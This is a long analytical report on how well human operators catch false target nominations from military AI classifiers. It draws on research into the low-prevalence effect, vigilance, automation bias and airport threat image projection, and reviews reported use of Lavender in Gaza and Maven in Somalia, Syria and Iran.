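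*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 papers. Rare targets shifted people's criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations but did not reliably change their sensitivity (d′). Professionals' criterion shifted no less than novices'. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

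*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches. This affects the choice of remedy, because telling operators to be more suspicious might correct a criterion that is too strict but will not help when their attention has drifted.

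### What carries over to a confirming operator

A confirming operator doesn't have to search for the object, because the software has already marked it. This lowers the risk of giving up a search too soon, but the operator could still stop examining the marked object too soon.

The shift in criterion is more likely to carry over. Wolfe and Van Wert also ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target, and people became more willing to say "target" and made more false alarms. An operator whose software is right 98% of the time faces similar odds, and would make the equivalent of a false alarm by approving a false nomination. People in that experiment did not answer "target" any faster than usual, so an army might not spot the problem from decision times.

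Whether the shift occurs may depend on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people one coloured dot at a time and asked whether it was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the colour range dropped from 50% to 10%. People who were told after each answer whether they were right became stricter about calling a dot blue, while those who were not told called more of the ambiguous dots blue. In both cases, d′ hardly changed.

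Targeting operators also judge one object at a time and seldom learn whether they were right. If they behaved like the people who judged dots without feedback, they would become more willing to call a nomination false as false nominations became rarer. They would then catch a larger share of the false nominations, but also wrongly reject a larger share of the correct ones.

Face-matching experiments resemble checking a machine's label more closely, because the person has to notice the occasional pair of photographs that show different people. Caruso and colleagues cite one in which people missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. In several search tasks, including one in which people looked for cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed this low-prevalence effect but did not reverse it.

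The baggage results therefore cannot establish whether a targeting operator's catch rate would fall, or by how much. An army would have to test this with its own displays, false nominations and feedback, and run the test long enough for any effect of prevalence to develop. Buser told screeners the prevalence of threats in advance, but its effect on how readily they reported a threat still grew over the first 20 minutes as they experienced that prevalence.

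Testing at a realistic prevalence takes a lot of operators' time. If 1% of nominations are false, collecting 100 decisions on false nominations requires 10,000 nominations, which take about 28 hours at ten seconds each. Sharing the work among 20 operators would give each of them about 500 nominations, about five of them false, which may be too few to show how an individual changes.

### A tenfold better classifier and a fourfold gain

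The following invented figures illustrate the earlier warning against applying an old catch rate to improved software.

| | Older classifier | Improved classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False nominations per 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| False approvals per 1,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Prediction if the catch rate had stayed at 80% | 20 | 2 |

The classifier makes a tenth as many false nominations, but false approvals fall only to a quarter of their earlier number. If the army used the better software to process 4,000 nominations in the time it used to spend on 1,000, false approvals would return to 20.

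The lower catch rate does not prove that the operator has become careless. Suppose d′ is 2 throughout and only the criterion moves. The wrongful rejection rate then falls from 12% to 2%, and the operator loses about 23 real targets per 1,000 nominations instead of 111. Under the signal detection model described earlier, a catch rate of 80% is best with the older classifier if a false approval is about 6.5 times as bad as a lost target. With the improved classifier and the same weighting, the best catch rate is 36%. The operator in the table has become less strict about nominations, but is still stricter than this optimum.

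If the wrongful rejection rate instead stays at 12% while the catch rate falls to 50%, d′ drops from 2 to about 1.2, which means the operator has become worse at telling false nominations from correct ones. Fatigue, inattention or loss of skill could cause this, but a change in prevalence alone usually would not.

### Hours on watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on airborne radar. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* summarises his finding that detection dropped markedly within the first 30 minutes of a watch, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.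 The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a later study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

In tests like Mackworth's, the signal lasts only a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it. A nomination normally stays on the screen until the operator decides or the alert expires. X-ray images of baggage also stay on the screen, and professional screeners sustain their detection performance much better than Mackworth's observers did. Buser's 71 screeners each did two one-hour tests. One group worked without stopping and the other took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Detection did not decline over the hour in either group.

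Buser then followed 41 screeners at a European airport for four months, with one group allowed to work for up to 60 minutes at a time. The share of test threats they found fell with time only when they were inspecting many images per minute. Buser describes an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez that had a similar result. Over sessions of up to 30 minutes, detection fell by two percentage points, and only among screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute.

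A two-point loss is small. It would lower a catch rate of 80% to 78% and raise false approvals from 20 to 22 per 100 false nominations. But the four-month study may understate the effect of long sessions, because screeners could stop early if they felt tired. Those who worked the full hour probably still felt alert.

Baggage screeners also have a steady supply of bags, while air defence crews may wait most of a day before anything happens, as Patriot crews did. That wait is closer to Mackworth's task, but comparable figures for such crews are hard to find. A night without sleep had no clear effect on the catch rate in the seabed experiment, but those operators were working through sonar scans rather than waiting idle for a sudden alert.

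*Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model* cites reports that low vigilance is one of the main reasons for armed drones' high accident rate. This is weak evidence about misidentification, because a crew can lose an aircraft without having nominated a target.

Performance may change over a long session without people getting worse at the task. In a four-hour laboratory study that Buser reviews, screeners became less willing to report threats. They found fewer threats in the last hour than in the first, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and their measured sensitivity did not decline. If a confirming operator became less willing to say that a nomination was wrong, the operator would confirm more false nominations.

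### Trust that grows between errors

Rest should reverse fatigue within a shift, but it would not reverse trust built up over weeks without a visible error. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People who had only the gauges to watch detected the failures well whether or not the reliability varied.

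A targeting operator who has other duties and uses software that performs steadily works in conditions similar to the worst of these. The operator may also overrate the software, because a false nomination that the operator approves looks like a correct one. With 20 nominations a day, 1% of them false, and a catch rate of 50%, the operator would notice no false nominations in about 61% of five-day weeks. If the operator's trust then grew and the catch rate fell further, the software would look even better. Wrongful rejections make the software look worse, because an operator who rejects a real target and never learns the truth will count it as another machine error.

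Laboratory studies can only reproduce this process over a shorter time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the results can't show how much of the drop came from trust built by those suggestions.

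*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports a study closer to target confirmation. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans on which an AI had marked some harmless structures. They had to dismiss these false marks, as operators must when a machine nominates the wrong target.

In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked cases unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The experts' resistance is encouraging, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the AI's errors considerably affected experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

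As in Uruzgan, doubt does not always lead to a different decision. Some people recognise a machine's error and still act on its advice. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors changed the patient's treatment plan to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly themselves. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with the help of an AI judge. They agreed much less with its planted errors than with its correct outputs, but revised their own ratings at similarly low rates in both cases (21% and 17%).

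The closest thing to a catch rate in this recent work comes from doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages, who caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). None of these studies tested people with a machine that is almost always right. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms and on about a quarter of the ratings in the teaching-video experiment.

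### Skill that fades without practice

Operators who mostly approve correct nominations get little practice at identifying objects for themselves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews evidence from other professions. After several clinics introduced AI into colonoscopy, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain part of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did.

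Gan and Gan also model an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With a mediocre automated checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With an excellent one, the organisation detects 99.3% while the checker works, but it stops paying for routine practice and detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The inputs are assumptions, so the results are not forecasts. For a targeting unit, a comparable failure might be a new type of decoy that suddenly raises the share of false nominations.

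Fatigue, growing trust and lost skill can all lower the catch rate, but they need different remedies. A trial could separate their effects as follows.

| Cause | Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Similar false nominations early and late in a shift | The catch rate recovers after rest |
| Growing trust | The start of a shift in an operator's first and eighth weeks | The catch rate and wrongful rejections fall together, and recover after news of an error |
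| Lost skill | Objects judged without the software's label, before and after months of use | d′ falls, and neither rest nor a warning restores it |

### Remedies and their measured effects

European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection before they take a break or rotate to another job. Buser found that breaks did not affect detection over an hour, although screeners without them reported more distress, and suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. For targeting, the results at high workload are a reason to keep sessions short when nominations arrive quickly, but they are little help in deciding how to rotate crews who are mostly waiting.

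In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised detection. It broke up long periods of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

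For a confirming operator, those false alarms would be real targets that the operator rejects. In the worked example, an operator with a d′ of 2 could return from a 50% catch rate to 80% just by becoming more suspicious. Per 1,000 nominations, the operator would then make three fewer false approvals but reject about 100 more real targets.

Ordinary feedback after every decision may enlarge the shift in criterion. Caruso and colleagues found an increase of about one standard deviation. Summaries at the end of a block of trials had no clear effect, but that evidence comes from a single paper. Feedback that exaggerates people's misses has made them more willing to report rare targets. An army could hardly use such feedback on operators, who also need accurate reports of the software's errors to know how far to trust the software. Withholding all feedback would deprive them of that information.

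Other remedies have helped in the laboratory but have not been tested on machine-nominated targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. Letting people correct hasty answers eliminated the prevalence effect in one early study, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites later work in which allowing corrections made only a marginal difference on hard tasks.

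Changing the question operators answer may be more promising. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with about 40 adults, in which people picked the item most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the effect and required no training. A targeting display could require the operator to name the most likely alternative to the software's label before approving that label. This would take time, and operators might soon start giving a stock answer.

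Practice requirements address lost skill more directly. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Gan and Gan point out that counting hours does not show whether people can still detect the relevant errors. A targeting unit would also have to test its operators regularly on unlabelled images.

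Inserting known errors into the work can give operators practice and test them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people missed fewer rare targets when they occasionally met known targets and then received feedback. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared in the probe trials, so practice on one kind of error may do little for another. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting probe trials did not improve sensitivity over having each image screened twice.

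## Planted test images in airport screening as a model for targeting

Few bags at an airport contain a bomb, so a screener's ordinary work gives little idea of how many bombs they would miss. Many airports therefore insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and count how many the screeners find, a technique called *threat image projection* (TIP). An army could similarly test its operators by adding *planted nominations*, which it knows to be false, to the queue and checking whether operators reject them.

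### How airports plant images and use the scores

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual system. The software picks between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags at random and adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from its library to the picture of each bag. The screener knows that such tests happen, but not when, and presses a button when anything looks suspicious. The system immediately shows whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

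A second version, which some airports use for checked baggage, shows complete recorded images of packed bags between the real ones. Staff can remove any that seem unrealistic beforehand. They can also include images of bags without a weapon, which lets them measure false alarms as well as misses.

A screener's score is the share of planted items they find. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets a monthly target and sends officers who fall short to remedial training. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the TSA also replaces images that nearly everyone finds and reviews those that many officers miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. This review needs care because removing hard but realistic images would raise scores even if no officer had improved.

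Keeping such a programme running takes effort. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results at all in 2013, partly because the software did not work with some new X-ray machines and staff had switched it off. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains that in Britain a contractor creates the threat items and checks the resulting images on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport ministry.

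The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to research on radar operators and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

### How well the scores predict real detection

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport had judged over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough to tell good screeners from poor ones with a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score affects someone's job, took 357 images in the first half-year and 728 in the last. The number rose as average scores climbed to around 90%, leaving little room for screeners to differ. The screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with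 the images.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. In nearly 1,200 of these tests, screeners found 79% of the items, a lower share than they found of the planted images. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test, which would take an average screener from 79% to about 85%. The planted score is therefore useful for comparing screeners, or the same screeners over time, but it overstates how many real weapons they would find.

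Unrealistic images are a likely reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these faults. The problem was much more common when the software added a weapon to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a packed bag (8%).

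Covert tests use real objects, but their results depend on how hard the tests are and whether the staff know about them. In tests reported by Police Magazine (2007), screeners missed fake bombs or bomb parts in 75% of 70 attempts at Los Angeles and 60% of 75 at Chicago O'Hare. The TSA said the tests had become harder, according to AviationPros' *Tougher TSA bomb tests raise stakes for screeners*. Agents used to put a gun or a large assembled bomb in an otherwise empty briefcase, but now they hid detonators in back braces.

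Tests are hard to keep secret when local staff run them. In 2015 a contractor repeated the TSA's local tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) describes two possible leaks. At one airport the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during the tests, and at another an officer said colleagues recognised the test bag because the testers always used the same one. For similar reasons, an army that let each unit test its own operators should expect the measured catch rates to be too high.

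### Planting a false nomination, step by step

Airports plant images of weapons that screeners should flag, whereas an army would plant harmless objects labelled as targets, which operators should reject. A miss is also much more serious in targeting, because the operator has approved an attack, while the screener has only let an ordinary bag through.

The best source of planted nominations is the classifier's own mistakes on recorded imagery, as in the trial proposed earlier. Testers can show the operator the original picture with the original label, without adding an object to the scene and creating the artefacts that airports struggle with. The collection should contain each kind of error roughly as often as the classifier makes it, including the ambiguous objects that operators find hard. It should also include recorded *correct* nominations, so that operators don't treat every sign of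 a recording as a sign of a test. Testers can also use these to measure wrongful rejections, just as airports use recorded harmless bags to measure false alarms.

Testers then have to insert the recording into the live queue at a random moment, with a plausible location, timestamp and intelligence record. This is feasible if operators judge still images or short clips at a desk. It is much harder for a tank crew using a system like ATLAS, because the turret would turn toward the supposed target and the crew would see an empty field.

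Adding an artificial object to the live picture would solve that problem only if the object looked real, and X-ray methods are little help with this. X-rays pass through both the weapon and the bag, so software can combine two images by multiplying them pixel by pixel, as *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes for cargo. In camera footage, an object hides what is behind it, may cast a shadow and has to stay in place as the camera moves. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) notes that planting threats in video streams is quite different from planting them in X-ray images.

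A planted target must never reach a weapon, even if the operator approves it. The safest design would send the approval to a test recorder that has no connection to fire control. As a second barrier, the fire control software could reject any target whose identifier appears on a separate list of plants. Both barriers fail if the operator passes the target on by voice, as the Predator crew did in Uruzgan, so the display must reveal the test as soon as the operator approves the nomination and before anyone else can act on it. Testers must then remove the plant from every map and target list it has reached.

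Operators who reject a nomination need not be told until the end of the shift whether it was a test. Airports tell screeners immediately, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system indicates that no planted item is present. An operator who rejected a nomination and then learned that it was not a test might make a similar mistake and reinstate it.

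For each plant, testers should record the kind of error, the time into the shift, the length of the queue and whether the operator approved it, rejected it or let it expire. The TSA's inspection office, which runs its own covert tests, is a good model for analysing the results. It decides before testing begins which results to exclude, such as those of officers who have already met the same test item, and reports a confidence interval with every detection rate. An army would probably keep its catch rates secret. The US government did so with the results of its 2015 covert tests, which the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general said were classified (DHS OIG, 2015). GAO still published the faults in the TSA's methods, so outside auditors could check a military programme without releasing its results.

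No armed force appears to have said publicly that it plants false nominations in a live targeting queue, though a classified programme could exist. The seabed experiment described earlier came close by adding simulated threats to recorded sonar scans, but it was a study, not routine monitoring. Defense One (2026) found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was trying to keep users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them.

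### How many planted nominations are enough

If operators' true catch rate were 90%, the chance of their rejecting 29 planted nominations in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Rejecting all 29 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the catch rate is above 90%. With 28 plants the chance would be 5.2%, just over the 5% limit. The table gives the numbers for other catch rates, and its last column assumes one plant per 100 nominations.

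| Catch rate to exceed, with 95% confidence | Plants needed if operators miss none | Plants needed if they miss one | Nominations needed if they miss none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 |

Testers have to choose the number of plants and permitted misses beforehand. If they kept going until operators had rejected 29 in a row, even a poor group would eventually pass. A test that permits no misses can also fail good operators. A group that catches 95% of false nominations has only a 23% chance of rejecting all 29, so a failure does not show that a group's catch rate is below 90%.

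This arithmetic treats every decision as independent, but one operator's decisions resemble each other because some people are better at the task than others. If each operator judges *m* plants and the correlation between decisions by the same operator is ρ, then *n* decisions carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 plants per operator and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the results carry only about a quarter of the information of independent trials. A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme. Around an average catch rate of 90%, it means that individual operators' rates have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points.

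It is therefore better to spread the plants over many people. If ten operators each judge 30 plants, their 300 decisions provide as much information as 77 independent ones, compared with 250 if 100 operators each judge three. Reusing a few images causes the same problem, because the result then depends heavily on those images.

Planted nominations are less suitable for assessing individual operators. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study judged an average of 345 planted images every six months. An operator who reviewed 20 nominations a day, with one plant per 100, would need 500 working days to see the 100 plants that gave a reliability of 0.7 at the airport. Most targeting units could use planted nominations to estimate the group's catch rate but not to rank its members.

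### Objections to planting

Planting makes false nominations more common, and operators may then catch a larger share of them, since people tend to miss what they seldom see. If 1% of nominations are false to begin with, adding one plant per 100 nominations roughly doubles the proportion that are false. If only 0.1% are false, it raises the proportion about elevenfold. Any resulting rise in the catch rate is real while the planting continues, and airports plant images partly to produce it. The higher rate is misleading if an assessor applies it to a unit that does not plant, or to the same unit after the programme ends. Testers could estimate the effect by giving comparable units different planting rates.

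Operators may also learn to recognise planted images. If a third of the plants are recognisable and operators catch all of those, but only 70% of the rest, the measured catch rate will be 80%. Using the classifier's recorded mistakes as plants should help, as should replacing images regularly. After a shift, testers could show operators a mix of planted and live nominations and ask them to guess which were planted. If they guess no better than chance, recognition is probably not inflating the score.

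A harder problem is that testers can plant only errors they know about. Suppose operators catch 90% of the planted kinds, but one false nomination in five is of a new kind that they never catch. The true catch rate is then 72%. The results at Los Angeles and O'Hare suggest how far detection can fall when testers think of something new. A separate team could invent decoys and unfamiliar situations for the collection, and investigators could add errors found after strikes, but the collection would still be incomplete. An assessor should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of error tested and not claim that these rates apply to other kinds.

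Airports' experience also shows that testing in a live queue is dangerous. At Los Angeles in 2002, a screener mistook a planted gun for a real one, and officials partly evacuated two terminals. The Los Angeles Times' *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed* reports that 15 flights were delayed. In Atlanta in 2006, a screener saw what looked like a bomb and pressed the button that should have revealed a test, but the system did not respond. AviationPros reports that officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights. SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Says Screener Goof Caused Evacuation at Chicago Midway* (2004) describes evacuations at three airports after screeners left stored training images of weapons open at the end of a shift and the next screeners could not tell whether the weapons were real.

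All these mistakes led to delays, because an airport that is unsure whether a weapon is real can stop and search. A targeting system that treated a planted target as real could kill someone, and one that treated a real missile as planted could leave a crew undefended. The two barriers described above reduce the first danger but increase the second, because any mechanism that blocks engagement of planted targets might also block a real engagement. For air defence and tank gunnery, where crews have seconds to decide, the risk is probably too great. For strikes planned over hours or days, an army could reduce it by planting targets only in quiet periods and testing the barriers on a separate system first.

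Finally, operators might reject real targets because they suspect a test. In 2023, a TSA officer in New Orleans saw a loaded rifle in a bag and assumed it was a planted image ("I thought it was a TIP"; TSA, 2023). He flagged it anyway, because screeners should respond to real and planted weapons in the same way. In targeting, the correct responses differ, so an operator who mistakes a real target for a test and rejects it loses that target.

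Some military personnel may already be reluctant to follow a machine. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, reports a test of 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. It found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when an attack risked high collateral damage. Averse operators may catch errors or reject real targets, depending on how often the machine is right. Frequent planting of false nominations could increase their aversion. Scoring operators on recorded correct nominations as well as false ones would discourage them from rejecting everything doubtful, and comparing rejection rates with and without planting would show whether they had become too suspicious.

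### Exercises, second reviewers and audits

Armies have other ways to estimate the catch rate, and none of them involves putting false targets in front of someone who can fire.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted nominations | Catch rate during real work | Danger in a live queue, and only known kinds of error |
| Exercise on a replica | Catch rate and wrongful rejection rate | Operators know that nobody will die |
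| Independent second review | Errors that one of two people notices | Both people may miss the same errors |
| Audit after strikes | System misidentification rate | Excludes nominations that operators rejected |

In an exercise on a replica, testers can use any mixture of nominations, with as many false ones as they want. The Israeli study shows that large numbers of serving personnel can take part. Testers can also overload the operators or cut their communications without endangering anyone. The results may still differ from those in combat, where the consequences are real, but an exercise is a better choice than planting for weapons that allow only seconds to decide.

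A second reviewer who judges each nomination without seeing the first decision can prevent mistaken attacks as well as help measure how often the first reviewer catches false nominations. Suppose investigators confirm that 40 of the nominations the second reviewer rejected were false, and the first reviewer had rejected 30 of those 40. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is then 75%. The true rate is probably lower, because people tend to find the same objects difficult. Using a second reviewer also doubles the reviewing work, so an army in a hurry may abandon the practice when it is most needed.

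Audits after strikes use real engagements and can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. If investigators examine 100 randomly chosen strikes and find that five hit something misidentified, the system misidentification rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. To calculate the catch rate, they would also have to investigate a random sample of rejected nominations, which armies have less reason to do. Strikes destroy evidence, and investigators may be unable to reach the site.

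For strikes planned over hours or days, an army could combine these methods. It could measure the catch rate in exercises, use a small number of planted nominations to check whether operators perform as well during real work, and audit a random sample of strikes to find new errors to include in both the exercises and the planted nominations. If operators caught 90% of false nominations in exercises but only 70% of the same kinds during real work, the lower figure would be the better estimate of their catch rate in combat.

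## Approving targets at high volume with Lavender and Maven

Israel reportedly used a system called Lavender to select people to attack in Gaza, and the United States has used its Maven software in Somalia, Syria and Iran. Neither country has published how many false nominations its operators rejected. The public record consists mostly of anonymous officials' statements to journalists, official denials and accounts of single strikes. This record isn't enough to calculate the share of false nominations that operators caught, but parts of it limit what that share could have been.

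### The officers' account of Lavender and Israel's denial

The main account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at the peak.

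About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. For alleged junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval".

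The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it directs its strikes only at military targets and operatives. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the IDF denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. The IDF added that analysts must independently examine every target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the IDF describes Lavender as a database, not a list of operatives it may attack.

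Part of that denial is hard to reconcile with footage +972 obtained of a 2023 lecture. In it, the head of an Israeli military data science centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranked the results. He also said people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that such a tool existed, but only the anonymous officers describe how little checking was done during the war.

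No later reporting appears to refute the claims directly. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge them unless the IDF gives access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding concerns the quality of the nominations and does not show how many bad ones officers rejected.

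### Why checking the list does not measure the approval step

The reported 90% estimates *p*, the share of nominations that are correct. If the sample contained 300 names and 270 were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. That would be fairly precise, but the 90% describes the list before anyone approved a strike. The staff who checked the sample were looking for errors and presumably had more time and information than the officers who later approved targets.

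If the officers' account is accurate, they checked only that a target was male, which limits the catch rate. This check catches every woman on the list, assuming the officer judges the voice correctly, but no man whom the software marked by mistake. Suppose 1,000 names include 100 false ones, of which 20 are women. The catch rate is then 20%, and the system misidentification rate falls from 10% to 8.2%. If half of the false names were women, the misidentification rate would still be 5.3%.

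The first figure is probably closer. The officers said the people misidentified included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and men who had been given an operative's phone. Most of those people were probably men. If analysts examined every target independently, as the IDF maintains, the catch rate could have been much higher, but the IDF has not released the results of those examinations.

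The 90% figure may not have applied for long either. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold, and Lavender then marked more police and civil defence personnel. Suppose the original list was 90% correct, and a lower threshold made it 50% longer, with only 60% of the added names correct. The longer list would be 80% correct, so the share of false nominations would have doubled since the check.

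The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but the stated targets were members of the military wings. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had trained it partly on data from civil defence workers, whom they loosely called Hamas operatives. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, some of the names they marked correct would have been false nominations.

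Unless officers had many other duties, the army could have asked them to spend longer checking each target. B. said he approved dozens of targets a day. Checking 36 targets would take 12 minutes at 20 seconds each, or six hours at ten minutes each. Another source defended the short checks by saying that junior militants were not worth the manpower.

The sample check would have made the catch rate easy to measure. The staff already knew which of the several hundred names were wrong, so they could have given the same names to other officers under the usual conditions and counted how many of the wrong ones those officers rejected. A sample of 300 would have contained only about 30 wrong names, so a catch rate of 50% would have had a confidence interval of about 31% to 69%. That would have been imprecise, but enough to distinguish a useful check from one that caught almost nothing.

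### What Maven's 60% accuracy refers to

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop algorithms that recognise objects in drone video and other imagery. Staff use the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir, to view the results alongside other intelligence and plan strikes. The published accuracy figures measure object recognition, so they do not describe the accuracy of every target on the platform.

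Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. No newer figure appears to be public. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that the algorithms had improved, particularly while the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment after the 2022 invasion, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in Iran.

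It is also unclear what share of Maven's nominations would have been correct. A score of 60% could mean that the software found 60% of the objects present, or that it correctly labeled 60% of the objects it was shown. The 84% figure does not resolve this, because it is for analysts identifying objects themselves rather than checking Maven's answers.

An assessor might still want to combine the two accuracy figures. If 60% of nominations were correct and analysts judged 84% of both true and false ones correctly, the system misidentification rate would be 11%. In bad conditions, with 30% of nominations correct, it would be 31%. Both results are probably too low, because the objects that confuse the software are likely to be harder than average for people too. Bad weather would also lower the analysts' accuracy below 84%.

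The software's confidence scores may not help analysts decide which nominations to doubt. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting AI that in 2021 was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed unsuitable training data. An operator who used that score to choose which nominations to check would have had little reason to examine most of the false ones.

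### A vehicle near Barisha and strikes in Somalia

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack about 300 metres away, drawing on Manson's book for Maven's role. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

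Barakat said the three men were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results. The men's civilian status is therefore officially disputed.

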